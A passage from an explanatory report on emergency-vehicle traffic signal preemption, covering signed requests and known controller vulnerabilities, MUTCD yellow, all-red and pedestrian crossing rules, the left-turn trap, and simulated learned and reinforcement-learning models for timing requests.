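Digital signatures offer stronger protection. The vehicle's unit uses a secret key to compute a signature from the contents of each request. The roadside unit checks the signature with a matching public key, which it gets from a certificate issued by a trusted authority. If anyone alters the request, the check fails. The certificate also lists the requests the vehicle may make, so a private car whose certificate covers only ordinary messages can't request preemption. Calgary's engineers confirmed that preemption did not work when a vehicle unit had no certificates.

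A signature alone does not stop replay, because a recorded message still carries a valid signature. The signed contents must include the time, and the receiver must reject old messages. Certificates also have to be renewed, and Calgary loaded several months' worth onto the vehicle units in advance. This keeps preemption working if a vehicle can't connect to the certificate service, but it also keeps a stolen unit usable for longer unless the city can revoke its certificates.

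Nor does a signature prove that the message is true. A certified fire engine with a bad satellite fix will sign the wrong position.

Attackers who take over a vehicle's electronics can also send false data without tampering with the roadside equipment. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal* (2020) contrasts this with direct attacks on the signal cabinet or the traffic management centre.

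Checks on the vehicle's status catch some of these errors, along with misuse by authorised crews. Calgary's units send a request only when the emergency lights are on and the parking brake is off. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) likewise recommends wiring emitters to the parking brake or transmission lever. A link to the dispatch system can confirm that the vehicle is on a call, but a police officer who comes across a crash may switch on the lights before any dispatch record exists. For police cars at least, it may be better to accept the request and log the missing record for review than to reject the request.

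The controller must also recognise what kind of vehicle sent the request. In Fairfax County, the signal software initially gave bus requests the same precedence as emergency ones. Engineers found the fault in testing and needed a software upgrade to correct it.

### Known weaknesses and what has been fixed

Authenticating requests does not stop an attacker who can command the signal controller directly, because that attacker does not need to forge a request. In 2014 a University of Michigan team, with official permission, broke into a local network of traffic signals. The team blamed a "systemic lack of security consciousness" in the design, according to Physics Today's *Researchers reveal vulnerability in traffic signal networks* (2014).

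Since 2005, emergency vehicles in the Netherlands have used a radio system called KAR to preempt traffic signals. The security researcher Alwin Peppels showed that an outsider could imitate it and turn a red light green, as DutchNews.nl's *Ready, steady, hack* (2024) reported. The attack works from a distance and can affect several junctions at once, according to heise's *Netherlands likely to replace tens of thousands of traffic lights by 2030*. Newer Dutch signals use a different system and are not vulnerable to this attack. The replacement programme began in 2016, but Security Management's *IT en OT living apart together* gives 2030 as its completion date, so the old and new systems will coexist until then.

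In *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers*, Gao and Liu (2026) found 17 flaws in three controllers with publicly available code. Two of the controllers had run real signals in field trials. Outsiders with network access could trigger four of the flaws without a password. Seven arose in ordinary operation or after a fault, with no attacker involved. The effects included conflicting greens and shortened pedestrian crossing times.

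Gao and Liu ran the software without a cabinet's conflict monitor. A monitor should catch conflicting greens, but it would probably miss a shortened crossing time. They tested corrections for three flaws in detail, and each one worked. One controller accepted commands from a sender that should only have supplied detector data, but rejected them once the messaging system's access controls were on. Cities still have to install these kinds of corrections and turn on access controls.

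### What a request should have to prove

The errors and attacks above lead to four requirements. Each is clearly needed, but the numerical limits depend on the junction, so those below are illustrative.

- The request must come from an identified vehicle with current permission to preempt signals. The city needs to renew certificates before they expire, revoke those of stolen units, and recognise vehicles from neighbouring services.
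- The position must be accurate enough to tell one approach from another. For the two roads 18 metres apart, a standard deviation of three metres or less would be a reasonable limit. A junction with no parallel roads could accept a larger error.
- The message must be recent. At 30 miles an hour, a two-second-old position is 27 metres out of date. A two-second limit would also block most replays, provided that the vehicle and the junction have synchronised clocks.
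- The request must expire unless the vehicle renews it. If the vehicle sends a message every second, the controller might drop the request after five seconds of silence. Even if one message in five went missing at random, the chance of losing any particular five in a row would be about one in 3,000. Real losses cluster behind buildings and lorries, so engineers should measure them on site. A longer limit would tolerate more losses but could keep a side street waiting for a vehicle that has turned off.

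If a request fails any of these checks, the controller should continue normal operation and log the reason. Telling the driver is harder. The standard status message can return the result to the vehicle, but Calgary's fire department chose not to install a display for it because crews already had too much information to handle on the way to a call. A confirmation light on the signal would avoid adding another screen to the cab.

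## Changing the lights without endangering anyone

When a signal accepts a priority request, it has to end the green for people who are already using it. Some are driving too fast to stop immediately, and others are partway across the road on foot or waiting in the middle of the junction to turn left. In the United States, section 4F.19 of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* governs this change. Its rules apply to all controllers, including those that use a trained model to make decisions.

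### How long the yellow and the all-red must last

In the manual, a Standard is mandatory, Guidance is a recommendation, and an Option is a permission. Wisconsin DOT's *Highway Traffic Signals*, the state's copy of the signal chapters, reproduces section 4F.19. The section's first Standard is that a controller entering preemption may not shorten or omit the yellow change interval or any red clearance interval that follows it.

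Shortening the yellow light for a fire engine is dangerous because cars need room to stop. A driver at 30 miles an hour who takes one second to react and then brakes at three metres per second squared, which is firm but comfortable, stops in about 43 metres. The car covers 54 metres during a four-second yellow, so a driver who is too close to stop can still reach the line before the red. If the controller cut the yellow to two seconds, the car would cover only 27 metres. A driver between 27 and 43 metres from the line could then neither stop comfortably nor reach it before the red, and might enter the junction just as the fire engine did.

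Section 4F.17 recommends a yellow of three to six seconds, with longer times for faster roads. Software may choose when a green ends, but the yellow must last equally long in every cycle of a timing plan, even if the side street looks empty. The all-red clearance may not shrink from one cycle to the next, but the controller may extend it when a detector indicates that a driver is about to run the red light. Cities may not use a flashing green or a countdown to warn drivers that a yellow is coming, since research has found more crashes where signals do this.

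Section 4F.19 makes one exception to the rule on red clearance. If a fire engine requests priority on the main road just after the signal there has turned yellow on schedule, the controller may finish the yellow and go straight back to green. The side street has not had its green yet, so an all-red would delay the engine without clearing anyone out of its way.

That exception applies only when the controller is entering preemption. While preemption is active or ending, a signal may not go directly from yellow to green. If two fire engines are travelling together and the first cancels its request on passing the junction, the controller may begin ending the green while the second is still approaching. On a strict reading, the controller must then complete the yellow and show red before giving the second engine a green. Keeping the request active until the last vehicle has passed avoids this.

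The rules for signal priority are stricter about pedestrians, as the comparison shows.

| Interval | Entering preemption | During preemption and on exit | Signal priority, as for buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow change | Full length | Full length | Full length |
| Red clearance | Full length, unless the same signal returns to green | Full length | Full length |
| Yellow directly to green | Allowed in the same signal | Forbidden | Forbidden |
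| WALK | Controller may shorten or omit it | No special permission to cut it | Controller may not cut it below the normal minimum, and may omit it only in limited cases |
| Pedestrian change interval | Controller may shorten or omit it | No special permission to cut it | Controller may not shorten or omit it |

A request may also arrive while a signal is restarting after a power cut, when drivers and pedestrians have had no signal to follow. The manual recommends taking care not to direct them into the emergency vehicle's path. For example, the controller can keep the signal dark or flashing for longer, or finish its normal start-up before responding.

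### A pedestrian with 39 feet still to cross

The permission to cut the pedestrian change interval is the most disputed part of section 4F.19. Suppose a fire engine is approaching on a main road 60 feet wide while the side street has the green. A pedestrian steps off the kerb to cross the main road just as the WALK signal ends. At the standard design walking speed of 3.5 feet per second, the pedestrian needs about 17 seconds to cross.

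The Colorado Department of Transportation's *Guidelines for Pedestrian Signal Timing* (2024) round such figures up, so the signal would allow 18 seconds. Part of that time can overlap with the side street's yellow and all-red. If the yellow lasts four seconds and the all-red two, the flashing signal needs to run for 12 seconds before the yellow begins.

Now the engine's request arrives as WALK ends, and the controller omits the 12 seconds of flashing. Only the yellow and the all-red remain, and in those six seconds the pedestrian walks 21 feet. When the main road turns green, the pedestrian still has 39 feet to cross, which takes another 11 seconds.

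Drivers with a green light must still yield to pedestrians lawfully in the crossing, but a tall vehicle in the next lane can block their view.

Keeping the full interval would delay the engine's green by 12 seconds in this case. The delay would be six seconds if the request arrived halfway through the flashing signal, and there would be none if nobody had been given a WALK signal. In a 90-second cycle with seven seconds of WALK and someone crossing every cycle, about one request in five would arrive during the WALK or the flashing signal, and the average delay over all requests would be just under two seconds.

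The delay is longer on wider roads. A 100-foot crossing needs 29 seconds, so protecting the pedestrian could delay the green by 23 seconds. With 22 seconds' notice, as in the earlier examples, the controller could allow the full 18 seconds on the narrower road, but any queue would have only four seconds to start moving.

### The dispute over cutting the crossing time

The 2009 edition of the manual let controllers shorten or omit the pedestrian change interval for any kind of preemption. *Shortening or omitting a pedestrian change interval when transitioning into preemption* (2013), from the National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (NCUTCD), proposed keeping that permission only for trains and for boats at movable bridges. The committee can recommend changes to the manual but cannot make them. An earlier draft excluded emergency vehicles, but members noticed that buses raised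 the same problem, so they listed the permitted cases instead.

The committee argued that trains and boats cannot stop or change course, whereas an ambulance usually can. The manual similarly ranks competing requests partly by how hard each vehicle is to stop. It recommends serving trains first, then boats, fire engines and ambulances, police cars, light rail and buses.

NCUTCD was also worried about the other drivers on the road. Emergency drivers train to watch for people still in the crossing, but other drivers may not know that preemption can cut the time pedestrians have to cross, and most take a green light to mean that the way is clear. In the worked example, the cars already queued at the stop line may endanger the pedestrian before the fire engine does.

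In December 2020 the Federal Highway Administration proposed much the same restriction. Its *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2023), the rule that introduced the 11th edition, summarises the public's response. Supporters said that the existing practice could endanger people who had not finished crossing. Opponents said that the extra delay would greatly reduce the value of preemption or make it "completely ineffective", especially in congestion. The summary does not identify these opponents, but emergency services had the most obvious reason to object. A third group wanted to protect pedestrians from train and boat preemption too.

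The Federal Highway Administration decided it had too little data on the size of either problem and dropped the proposal. The 2023 text lists cutting the pedestrian intervals as an Option, so a city may do it but does not have to.

The opponents are right that the delay can matter. In light traffic, an early request can make up for it, but when the engine is stuck behind a queue, a later green means a later arrival. Still, "completely ineffective" is hard to accept as a general claim, because on the 60-foot road full protection delays the green by 12 seconds at worst, and for most requests it adds no delay.

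If response time matters as much as the Japanese cardiac arrest registry suggests, a 12-second delay would mean about one fewer good outcome in every 2,000 cardiac arrests. Several delays on one journey would add up, but most emergency calls are less sensitive to time than a cardiac arrest. This harm has to be weighed against the chance that a driver hits someone who is 39 feet from the kerb when the light turns green. If that chance is well above one in 2,000, the full interval is the safer choice even for a cardiac arrest. Regulators had no measurement of that chance in 2023, and measuring it would do more to settle the dispute than another round of comments.

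The national committee returned to the subject in 2024, when its pedestrian task force proposed changes to the rules on entering preemption and signal priority. The council unanimously approved the proposal, 24A-PED-02, on 28 June, according to NCUTCD's *2024 Midyear Meeting* (2024). The vote shows broad agreement among the engineers, road agencies and other groups represented there. It is weaker evidence of agreement among the emergency services, because the council included a police chiefs' association but no fire or ambulance association.

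Only the federal government can change the national standard, so the vote left it as it was. The Federal Highway Administration's *National Standards for Traffic Control Devices* (2026) revised the 11th edition in March 2026, but described its changes as technical corrections with "no substantive impact". A policy change is more likely in the 12th edition. NCUTCD's *2025 Annual Meeting* (2025) records that federal officials were planning listening sessions on that edition in January 2025. A year later, a working group had drafted ideas for it.

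States can be more cautious than the national manual. The Colorado Department of Transportation acknowledges that the manual permits the cut but advises engineers to avoid it. The North Carolina Department of Transportation's *TSMO Unit Design Manual Part 1* (2021) refers to a "Ped Clear Before Preempt Time" for emergency vehicles, which suggests that its engineers can set aside crossing time before preemption begins. Designers therefore have to check local rules. According to the draft minutes of NCUTCD's January 2026 meeting, *2025 Midyear Meeting* (2026), federal officials expected 20 states to adopt the 11th edition unchanged, 10 to write their own manuals and the rest to add a supplement or something similar.

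British practice avoids most of this dispute. Engineers there call the time between one green and the next conflicting green the intergreen. At junctions with pedestrian signals, it includes the time people need to finish crossing. A fire engine can make a "hurry call", which brings its green forward, but the controller still completes the intergreen, so pedestrians keep their time to clear the road much as drivers do under the American manual. The amber (yellow) lasts a standard three seconds whatever the speed limit.

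Until someone measures the risk, an American city has good reason to keep the full interval by default. It could make exceptions at junctions where the crossing is long, few people walk, and late greens have demonstrably delayed emergency vehicles.

Sensors may eventually make the choice easier. The manual allows signals to adjust the crossing time automatically by detecting pedestrians, though Colorado has not typically installed such equipment. With a reliable detector, the controller could skip the rest of the interval once the crossing was empty. This would help most where the signals show WALK in every cycle, as they often do in city centres, because the flashing signal frequently runs with nobody in the road. The detector would have to confirm that the crossing was empty, because a controller that relied on a lack of detections would endanger anyone still crossing when the sensor failed.

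### Pedestrians who cannot see, hear or hurry

A pedestrian who sees the countdown vanish and hears a siren may run or step back. NCUTCD pointed out that deaf pedestrians may not hear the siren, and that blind pedestrians may be unable to see the signal change or judge the vehicle's location and distance. Someone who uses a walking frame may understand what is happening but be unable to move faster.

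Accessible pedestrian signals use sound and vibration to let blind people know when WALK begins. A signal that indicates only WALK doesn't warn someone already crossing that preemption has cut the time left to finish. An audible warning might help some people, but it could also leave them unsure whether to go on or turn back. If the signal keeps the full crossing time, pedestrians don't have to make that decision in the middle of the road.

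American disability law also applies to pedestrian signals. The 2023 federal rule removed the manual's advice on when to consider accessible signals and referred cities to the law instead. It cited cases from Chicago, New York City and Nassau County in which courts found that the law requires jurisdictions to make pedestrian signals accessible. Those rulings concern access to signals in general, so they do not settle whether a city may shorten pedestrians' crossing time to let a fire engine through.

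Even the committee's 2013 proposal would have left some slow walkers exposed to traffic, because it still allowed the controller to cut WALK short. Someone who walks at 2.5 feet per second needs 24 seconds to cross the 60-foot road. In normal operation, a person who sets off at the start of a seven-second WALK has 25 seconds to cross. If a priority request ends the WALK after one second, that person has only 19 seconds and is still more than 12 feet from the kerb when the main road's signal turns green.

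The manual recommends considering a slower walking speed where slow walkers or wheelchair users regularly cross. If preemption is allowed to shorten the WALK at such a junction, the designer should base the flashing interval on that slower speed, so that people do not need part of the WALK to finish crossing.

### The left-turn trap

Drivers waiting to turn left face a different danger, called the left-turn trap or yellow trap. At many American junctions, they turn on an ordinary round green light after giving way to oncoming traffic. When that light turns yellow, they usually expect oncoming drivers to have a yellow too and to stop, so they complete the turn. The trap occurs when the oncoming traffic still has a green.

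Preemption can create a "yellow trap" for drivers turning left. Suppose a fire engine is heading south on a main road where both directions have a green, and a northbound driver is waiting in the junction to turn left. The engine also needs to turn left, so the preemption plan stops northbound traffic and keeps the southbound green. The waiting driver sees yellow, assumes that southbound traffic is stopping too, and turns across the engine's path.

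The controller complies with section 4F.19 throughout, since the yellow and the all-red can both run in full. The conflict monitor would not react either, because no two conflicting movements have a green. Wisconsin DOT's text refers to further rules in section 4F.01 on showing a round yellow to drivers who may turn left after giving way. An engineer who checks a preemption plan only against section 4F.19 could therefore miss the problem.

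*Preventing Yellow Trap in Signal Preemptions*, a page on a personal website, argues that designers too often protect the emergency vehicle in ways that endanger other drivers. It gives no crash figures, so it doesn't show how often the trap causes harm, but its explanation of how the trap works follows directly from the order of the lights. It also points out that a crash would block the route that preemption was meant to clear.

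If the engine is going straight ahead, the simplest remedy is to leave both directions green. Where the plan has to stop one direction, the website recommends giving left turns a separate signal with a flashing yellow arrow, which tells drivers they may turn after giving way. The arrow keeps flashing while oncoming traffic has a green, even if the signal beside it for traffic going straight ahead turns red, so it doesn't mislead waiting drivers into thinking that oncoming traffic is stopping. They still have to notice the fire engine and wait for it. If the signal allows left turns only on a green arrow, drivers don't have to make that judgement, but they can wait longer to turn at other times.

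Flashing arrows don't work in a lane shared by drivers turning left and drivers going straight on. According to the website, such a junction needs a longer sequence. The signals could stop both directions together, let the waiting drivers clear the junction during the yellow and the all-red, and then give a green only to the engine's approach. With the timings used above, the engine would face six seconds of yellow and red on a road that had been green. Skipping the all-red under section 4F.19's exception would save two of those seconds, but it could release southbound traffic into a car still turning. The exception is therefore a poor choice wherever drivers turn left on a round green.

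### Returning to normal timing

The trap can recur when preemption ends. If the controller jumps to another part of its normal cycle, it may stop one direction while oncoming traffic keeps its green. *Preventing Yellow Trap in Signal Preemptions* advises restoring the movements that preemption had stopped, and giving drivers waiting to turn enough time to clear before the normal sequence resumes. A design that serves any phase twice during preemption also needs checking, because the repeated phase can end one direction's green early.

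After a preemption, the controller has to get back in step with the neighbouring signals. Suppose the signals along a road share a 90-second cycle, and a preemption leaves one junction running 30 seconds late. The controller can catch up by shortening its next few cycles, or it can fall another 60 seconds behind, which makes it one full cycle late and puts it back in step.

Pedestrians limit how quickly the controller can catch up. If people are crossing the 60-foot main road, the side street's phase must last at least 25 seconds: seven of WALK, 12 of flashing DON'T WALK, and six of yellow and all-red. The controller can therefore take only five seconds from the side street in each cycle. If it also takes ten from the main road, it recovers 15 seconds per cycle and is back in step after two shortened cycles, or two and a half minutes.

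The other method is to hold the main road's green for an extra 60 seconds. This restores coordination sooner, but drivers on the side street must wait another minute just after losing their green to the fire engine. Spreading the 60 seconds over three longer cycles disrupts traffic less but takes five and a half minutes.

Software could reasonably choose among these methods according to the queues on each road. It could not shorten pedestrian crossing time to speed up recovery, because section 4F.19 permits this only on entry to preemption. Near a busy fire station, where another request may interrupt the recovery, the quicker method may be better even though it delays side-street traffic more.

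## Timing the change along the route

If a priority request arrives too late, the emergency vehicle gets a green light but sits behind cars that have just begun to pull away. If it arrives too early, side-street traffic waits at a red light for a vehicle still far off. A fixed check-in point cannot avoid both problems, because the lead time required at a junction changes from one signal cycle to the next.

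### How much notice a junction needs

If a fire engine is travelling at 40 miles an hour towards a red light, with eight cars queued in its lane, the signal must first end the side street's green, which takes four seconds of yellow and two of all-red. The queue then needs about 18 seconds to clear, with two for the first driver to react and two more for each car. The engine can pass without braking only if the request goes out 24 seconds ahead, when it is about 1,400 feet (430 metres) from the stop line.

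These are ordinary values for such a road. At 40 miles an hour, the Federal Highway Administration's archived *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* gives a yellow of 3.9 seconds and, for a junction 90 feet wide, an all-red of 1.9 seconds. Its formula for clearing a queue, three seconds plus two per car, gives 19 seconds for eight cars.

The engine may need much more notice if a pedestrian has just started across a 60-foot road, which takes 17 seconds to cross. Some agencies finish the crossing time before the yellow begins, according to FHWA. If they also don't shorten it during preemption, the engine needs 41 seconds' notice, or about 2,400 feet. If the crossing time overlaps the yellow and the all-red, the engine needs about 35 seconds' notice.

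A fixed check-in point 1,000 feet from the stop line gives the controller only 17 seconds at this speed. The yellow and all-red take six seconds, and about four of the eight cars move off in the remaining 11, so the engine has to brake for the rest. If the controller also lets a pedestrian finish crossing, the light is still red or just turning green when the engine arrives.

A very long queue may stop the engine before it reaches the check-in point. At 25 feet per car, 40 cars in one lane stretch back 1,000 feet. Roy and colleagues point out that an engine at the end of such a queue cannot trigger the request until the cars ahead have moved.

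Even 24 seconds is too short on a busy road, because more cars arrive while the queue is clearing. *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008), a theoretical paper, includes these cars when it calculates how long the light must stay green to clear a queue. If one car joins the lane every six seconds, six more arrive before the queue has cleared, and the engine needs 36 seconds' notice.

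### What an early request costs

Requesting every green from a mile away could prevent most late greens, but it can hold side streets longer than necessary. At 40 miles an hour, a mile gives the signal 90 seconds' notice. If 24 seconds would have been enough, the side street waits an extra 66 seconds. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) cites Yun and colleagues' finding that poorly coordinated preemption adds 18 to 32 seconds of delay for each vehicle on the crossing road.

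Requesting signal preemption earlier has quickly diminishing returns for the emergency vehicle. *Strategy Analysis and Evaluation for Emergency Vehicle Preemption and Transit Signal Priority* (Guin, Roy and colleagues, 2023), a report for Georgia's transport department, describes cases in a simulation where saving the vehicle another tenth of a second required around 100 seconds of extra preemption.

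Roy and colleagues warn that unexpected queues on the side streets during a long hold could also create safety problems. If the controller has a maximum preemption time, a request sent too early may expire before the engine arrives.

Engineers can reduce some of the delay to other traffic by changing how signals recover after an emergency vehicle passes. Guin and colleagues tested a recovery setting that first serves the movements that have waited longest. Side-street journeys took significantly less time than under the controller's default setting, while the fire engine's average speed barely changed (39.4 miles an hour instead of 39.7).

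### Predicting when the vehicle will arrive

The simplest way to predict when the vehicle will arrive is to divide its distance from the stop line by its speed. A detector buried in the road registers only that the vehicle has passed, so the engineer has to assume a speed, as the National Academies note, and the actual speed may differ with traffic. Satellite positioning provides the vehicle's current speed.

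Live speed still predicts arrival time poorly when there is a queue ahead. A fire engine 1,400 feet away at 40 miles an hour should arrive in 24 seconds. If it has to slow to 20 miles an hour halfway there, it takes 36 seconds. The prediction is also partly circular, because the arrival time depends on whether the queue has cleared, which depends on when the request went out.

Bus priority has the same difficulty. Guin and colleagues simulated a controller that accepts only one fixed estimate of the travel time from the detector to the stop line. When the estimate was too short, the extended green could end before a delayed bus arrived. When it was too long, the controller could refuse an extension the bus could have used. With traffic at the junction's capacity, 23 of 134 extended greens ended too soon. Preemption normally holds the green until the vehicle has passed, so if an emergency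 vehicle is late, most of the extra waiting falls on side-street traffic.

The errors are far larger over a whole journey. In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) used 20,738 ambulance trips in southern Sweden to train and test software that would help dispatchers choose an ambulance. The best model was wrong by 4.4 minutes on average. Journey times on the same route at the same hour typically had a standard deviation of about seven minutes. Half of all trips took 31 minutes or less, but one in 20 took more than 70. Some of those long times may be recording errors, because staff sometimes log a departure or arrival late.

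About 70% of these trips were routine, and the study did not look at the last few hundred metres before a signal. Its results still suggest that software has to keep revising its estimate as the vehicle moves, and should not schedule a whole route of green lights from the estimate made at dispatch.

Abid and colleagues also had the software predict a range. It measured its errors on past trips it was not trained on, then picked a margin wide enough to cover 90% of those errors. A fixed margin of 8.8 minutes either way covered 89% of the test trips, but only about 83% of the longest quarter. A method that widened the range for less predictable trips covered between 89% and 92% at every trip length. A signal system could use a range in the same way. If the engine will probably arrive in 30 to 45 seconds, the controller should be ready in 30 seconds.

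### Timing the request from the queue

Guin and colleagues tested a rule that bases the notice on the length of the queue. For *n* queued cars, the system sends the request 9 + 4*n* seconds before the engine is due. This allows 4 + 2*n* seconds for the queue, 2*n* for cars still moving between the queue and the engine, and five for changing the lights. The rule assumes there are as many of these moving cars as queued ones.

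The rule gives nine seconds of notice on an empty road, 17 with two queued cars and 41 with eight. A check-in point 1,000 feet away also gives 17 seconds at 40 miles an hour. Five seconds is slightly less than the yellow and all-red used above and leaves no time for a pedestrian to finish crossing, so a city that protects crossing time would have to lengthen the notice.

In the simulation, a fixed check-in point saved the fire engine an average of 73 seconds over the whole route, and the queue-based rule saved 142. The report's summary gives lower figures, 55 and 125, but in both sets the queue-based rule saved about twice as much time. At one side street, the average journey took 107 seconds without preemption, 130 with the fixed check-in point and 131 with the queue-based rule, so switching from the fixed point to the queue-based rule delayed drivers there by only one more second.

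The rule's weakness is that it requires queue measurements. Most road detectors only register passing cars, and too few cars transmit their positions to provide the missing data. The same team therefore trained a model to time the request using data already collected on the roads.

### Training a model to find the latest useful moment

Roy and colleagues simulated 6.2 miles of Peachtree Industrial Boulevard in Gwinnett County, Georgia, between 5 and 6 p.m. The simulation has 25 signalised junctions on and around the road, and the signals share a 160-second cycle. The fire engine preempts eight consecutive junctions, and seven of them have their own learned model.

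To create training examples, the team searched for the latest harmless request time, meaning the last moment a request can go out without delaying the engine. The search range initially runs from when the engine enters the simulated road to when it has passed the previous junction and is within 1,000 feet of the stop line, which is when a conventional system sends its request. The program reruns the simulation with a request time within that range. It tries a later time if the engine gets through just as fast and an earlier one if the engine is delayed, so each rerun narrows the range.

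Because saving the last fraction of a second can have large drawbacks, the team also ran a relaxed search, which accepts any request time that gets the engine through a junction within two seconds of its best time. They call the result the "ideal" solution.

The team used 32 entry times, five seconds apart, to cover the whole signal cycle, and ran each with five random variations in traffic, making 160 runs. They trained the models on 96 runs, used another 32 to choose between the models, and held out the remaining 32 for the final test.

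Each second of a run provides one training example. The inputs include the engine's distance from the signal, the time since it entered the road, the colours of this signal and its neighbours, and whether neighbouring junctions are already in preemption. Detectors 200 to 500 feet before the stop line also supply a count of passing cars. The model receives up to 160 seconds of this history.

Roy and colleagues used training labels that rise gradually from 0, when the engine enters, to 1, at the right moment to send the request. If the labels instead stayed at 0 until that moment and it came after 100 seconds, a model that never sent a request would be correct about 99% of the time. The trained model predicts the label's value every second, and the system sends the request once the prediction reaches a cutoff between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the junction.

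The label is supposed to stay below the cutoff when an early request would not help. Under the published settings, however, the label's maximum in those cases equals or exceeds the cutoff at all seven junctions, and exceeds it by 0.08 at one. The models therefore probably send some unnecessary early requests.

That tendency fits the way the team chose the models, which was to pick the lowest score on this formula:

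score = (0.1 × unneeded seconds + missed seconds) ÷ correct seconds

A second is unneeded if the model called for preemption too early, and missed if the model should have called for it but didn't. A missed second counts ten times as much as an unneeded one. If two models have the same number of correct seconds, a model with 30 unneeded seconds and 1 missed second therefore scores better than a model with no unneeded seconds and 5 missed seconds. A neural network scored best at every junction.

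The ten-to-one ratio is a policy choice that the team says an agency could change. A designer could also apply it to an uncertain arrival time. If a second of delay to the engine counts ten times as much as a second of unnecessary green, the weighted sum of the two is lowest on average when the engine has a one-in-eleven chance of arriving before the road is clear. For normally distributed arrival errors with a standard deviation of five seconds, that means clearing the road about seven seconds before the expected arrival.

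### How fast the simulated engine travelled

The table gives the engine's average speed in the held-out runs. The last column converts each speed into the time needed to travel a mile.

| How the system times the request | Average speed (mph) | Seconds per mile |
|---|---|---|
| No preemption | 31.4 | 115 |
| Fixed check-in point | 34.4 | 105 |
| Queue-based rule | 39.3 | 92 |
| Relaxed search ("ideal") | 41.6 | 87 |
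| Learned model | 42.5 | 85 |
| Strict search for the fastest trip | 43.4 | 83 |

The two searches are benchmarks that no city could use on the road, because they find the best moment by replaying the same traffic repeatedly. The learned model came close to both without information about future traffic. It was slightly faster than the relaxed search, which Guin and colleagues describe as the source of its training examples, perhaps because it tends to send requests early.

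The learned model saved about 20 seconds a mile compared with the fixed check-in point. More than half of that saving came from timing requests by the queue, which a one-line formula can do. The model saved another seven seconds a mile over this queue-based rule, delayed side-street traffic less, and didn't need queue measurements. Its total preemption time was not significantly different from that of the relaxed search, though 32 runs might be too few to detect a modest difference.

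### What the model can change

The model can send a preemption request before the engine reaches the conventional point, 1,000 feet from the stop line, but it can't delay the request past that point. If the model hasn't sent a request by then, the system sends one anyway. The engine therefore still gets conventional preemption if the model fails to respond, provided that the fallback doesn't rely on the same failed computer or radio link. In either case, the ordinary controller times the yellow, the all-red and the green.

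This design does not limit how early a request can be sent. The engine took more than seven minutes to cover the route even with the queue-based rule, so a faulty model that sent every request at the start could keep the last side street waiting for most of that time. Setting a maximum notice period for each junction would prevent this. The period would need to be long enough to clear a heavy queue and let a pedestrian finish crossing, perhaps 60 seconds on the figures above.

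Roy and colleagues plan to relax the 1,000-foot minimum in later work. That could reduce unnecessary preemption, but the model could then request the engine's green light later than a conventional system would, or not at all. They also say their method requires changing the controller's preemption parameters in real time. A connection that can change these parameters might alter more than the request time, so a city should restrict it to placing and cancelling requests.

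### One road at one rush hour

All these results come from a simulation of one road during one peak hour, and the team has not tried the model on a real road. Guin and colleagues tested an earlier version with traffic cut to three quarters and then half, with different entry times for the engine, and on only part of the route. None of these changes made a significant difference. When they ran the signals with real controller software, every method was one to two miles an hour slower, but the learned model still saved about 115 seconds compared with no preemption. They expect each new road to need its own trained model.

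A second fire engine was harder to accommodate. When it followed the first within 90 seconds, one long preemption served both. The second engine was slowest when it followed by about 200 seconds, probably because the signals had just begun serving the side streets again and had to finish a minimum green.

Unlike a real engine, the simulated one also never passes a red light or crosses the centre line, and in the main comparison other drivers do not pull over for it. When Guin and colleagues added drivers who pull over, the time saved by preemption fell from about 140 seconds to 90. The speeds in the table therefore probably overstate how much a real crew would gain.

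The models also depend on the crew keeping to a planned route, because they start only when the engine has specified one.

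## Choosing routes and running many signals with learned controllers

Roy and colleagues' model decides when to request each green light along a route someone has already chosen. Other researchers want software to choose the route too, or to set the lights at every junction along it. The main studies have all used simulated traffic, and most compared their software with signals that gave emergency vehicles little or no priority.

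### Why the route and the signals depend on each other

A route planner that ignores which signals can be cleared will sometimes choose the slower road. Suppose an ambulance can take either of two roads to a patient. The main road takes 90 seconds to drive and has five signals, while the back road takes 120 seconds and has two. If each signal adds 15 seconds on average, the main road takes 165 seconds and the back road 150. If preemption can clear every signal in time, the main road takes 90 seconds and the back road 120. But if a train is about to hold one of the main road's signals at red for 45 seconds, the main road takes 135 seconds and the back road is faster again.

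The signals also change the traffic that the planner is predicting. Keeping the main road's lights green stops cars on every street that crosses it. If the ambulance then has to turn off, perhaps because of a crash ahead, it may join a queue that its own preemption created.

Clearing a road for an ambulance can also delay it further along its route. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, a learned controller sometimes moved cars out of the ambulance's way and into a road that was already full. The resulting jam delayed the ambulance more than a gentler plan would have. This happened in the heaviest traffic simulated, with three times as many cars entering as during training.

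Su (2025), in *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas*, a doctoral dissertation at New York University, argues that software should therefore choose the route and the signals together and keep revising both. Earlier methods usually picked a route first and then cleared its lights. Su also argues that recalculating the shortest route at every junction takes too much computing. That is less convincing for the dissertation's networks, which have a few dozen junctions, because an ordinary computer can find the shortest route through them in well under a second. The better argument is that the calculation needs a travel time for each road, and the signals keep changing those times.

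### State, action and reward

A reinforcement learning system repeatedly reads the state, a set of numbers describing the current situation, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a score for what happened next. Over many simulated trips, it adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. The resulting rule for choosing an action in each state is called a policy.

In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration*, the state contains ten numbers for each junction on the ambulance's route. Four show which phase is green, four show how full each approach is, one gives the ambulance's remaining distance to the junction, and one gives the time. Every five seconds, the software picks one of four phases at each junction. A route with seven junctions therefore has a state of 70 numbers and 4⁷, or 16,384, possible actions.

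The reward determines how the software weighs the ambulance against everyone else. A simple version subtracts both kinds of delay:

reward = −(*w* × seconds the ambulance waits) − (total seconds other drivers wait)

Suppose an ambulance is approaching a junction where 30 drivers are using the side street's green. If the software ends that green at once, the ambulance does not wait, but each driver waits 20 seconds, for a reward of −600. If the software extends the green a little, the ambulance waits eight seconds and each driver waits five. With a weight *w* of 50 on the ambulance's wait, the reward for extending the green is −400 − 150 = −550, so the software delays the ambulance. With a weight of 60, it is −480 − 150 = −630, so the software ends the green at once. The choice changes at a weight of about 56.

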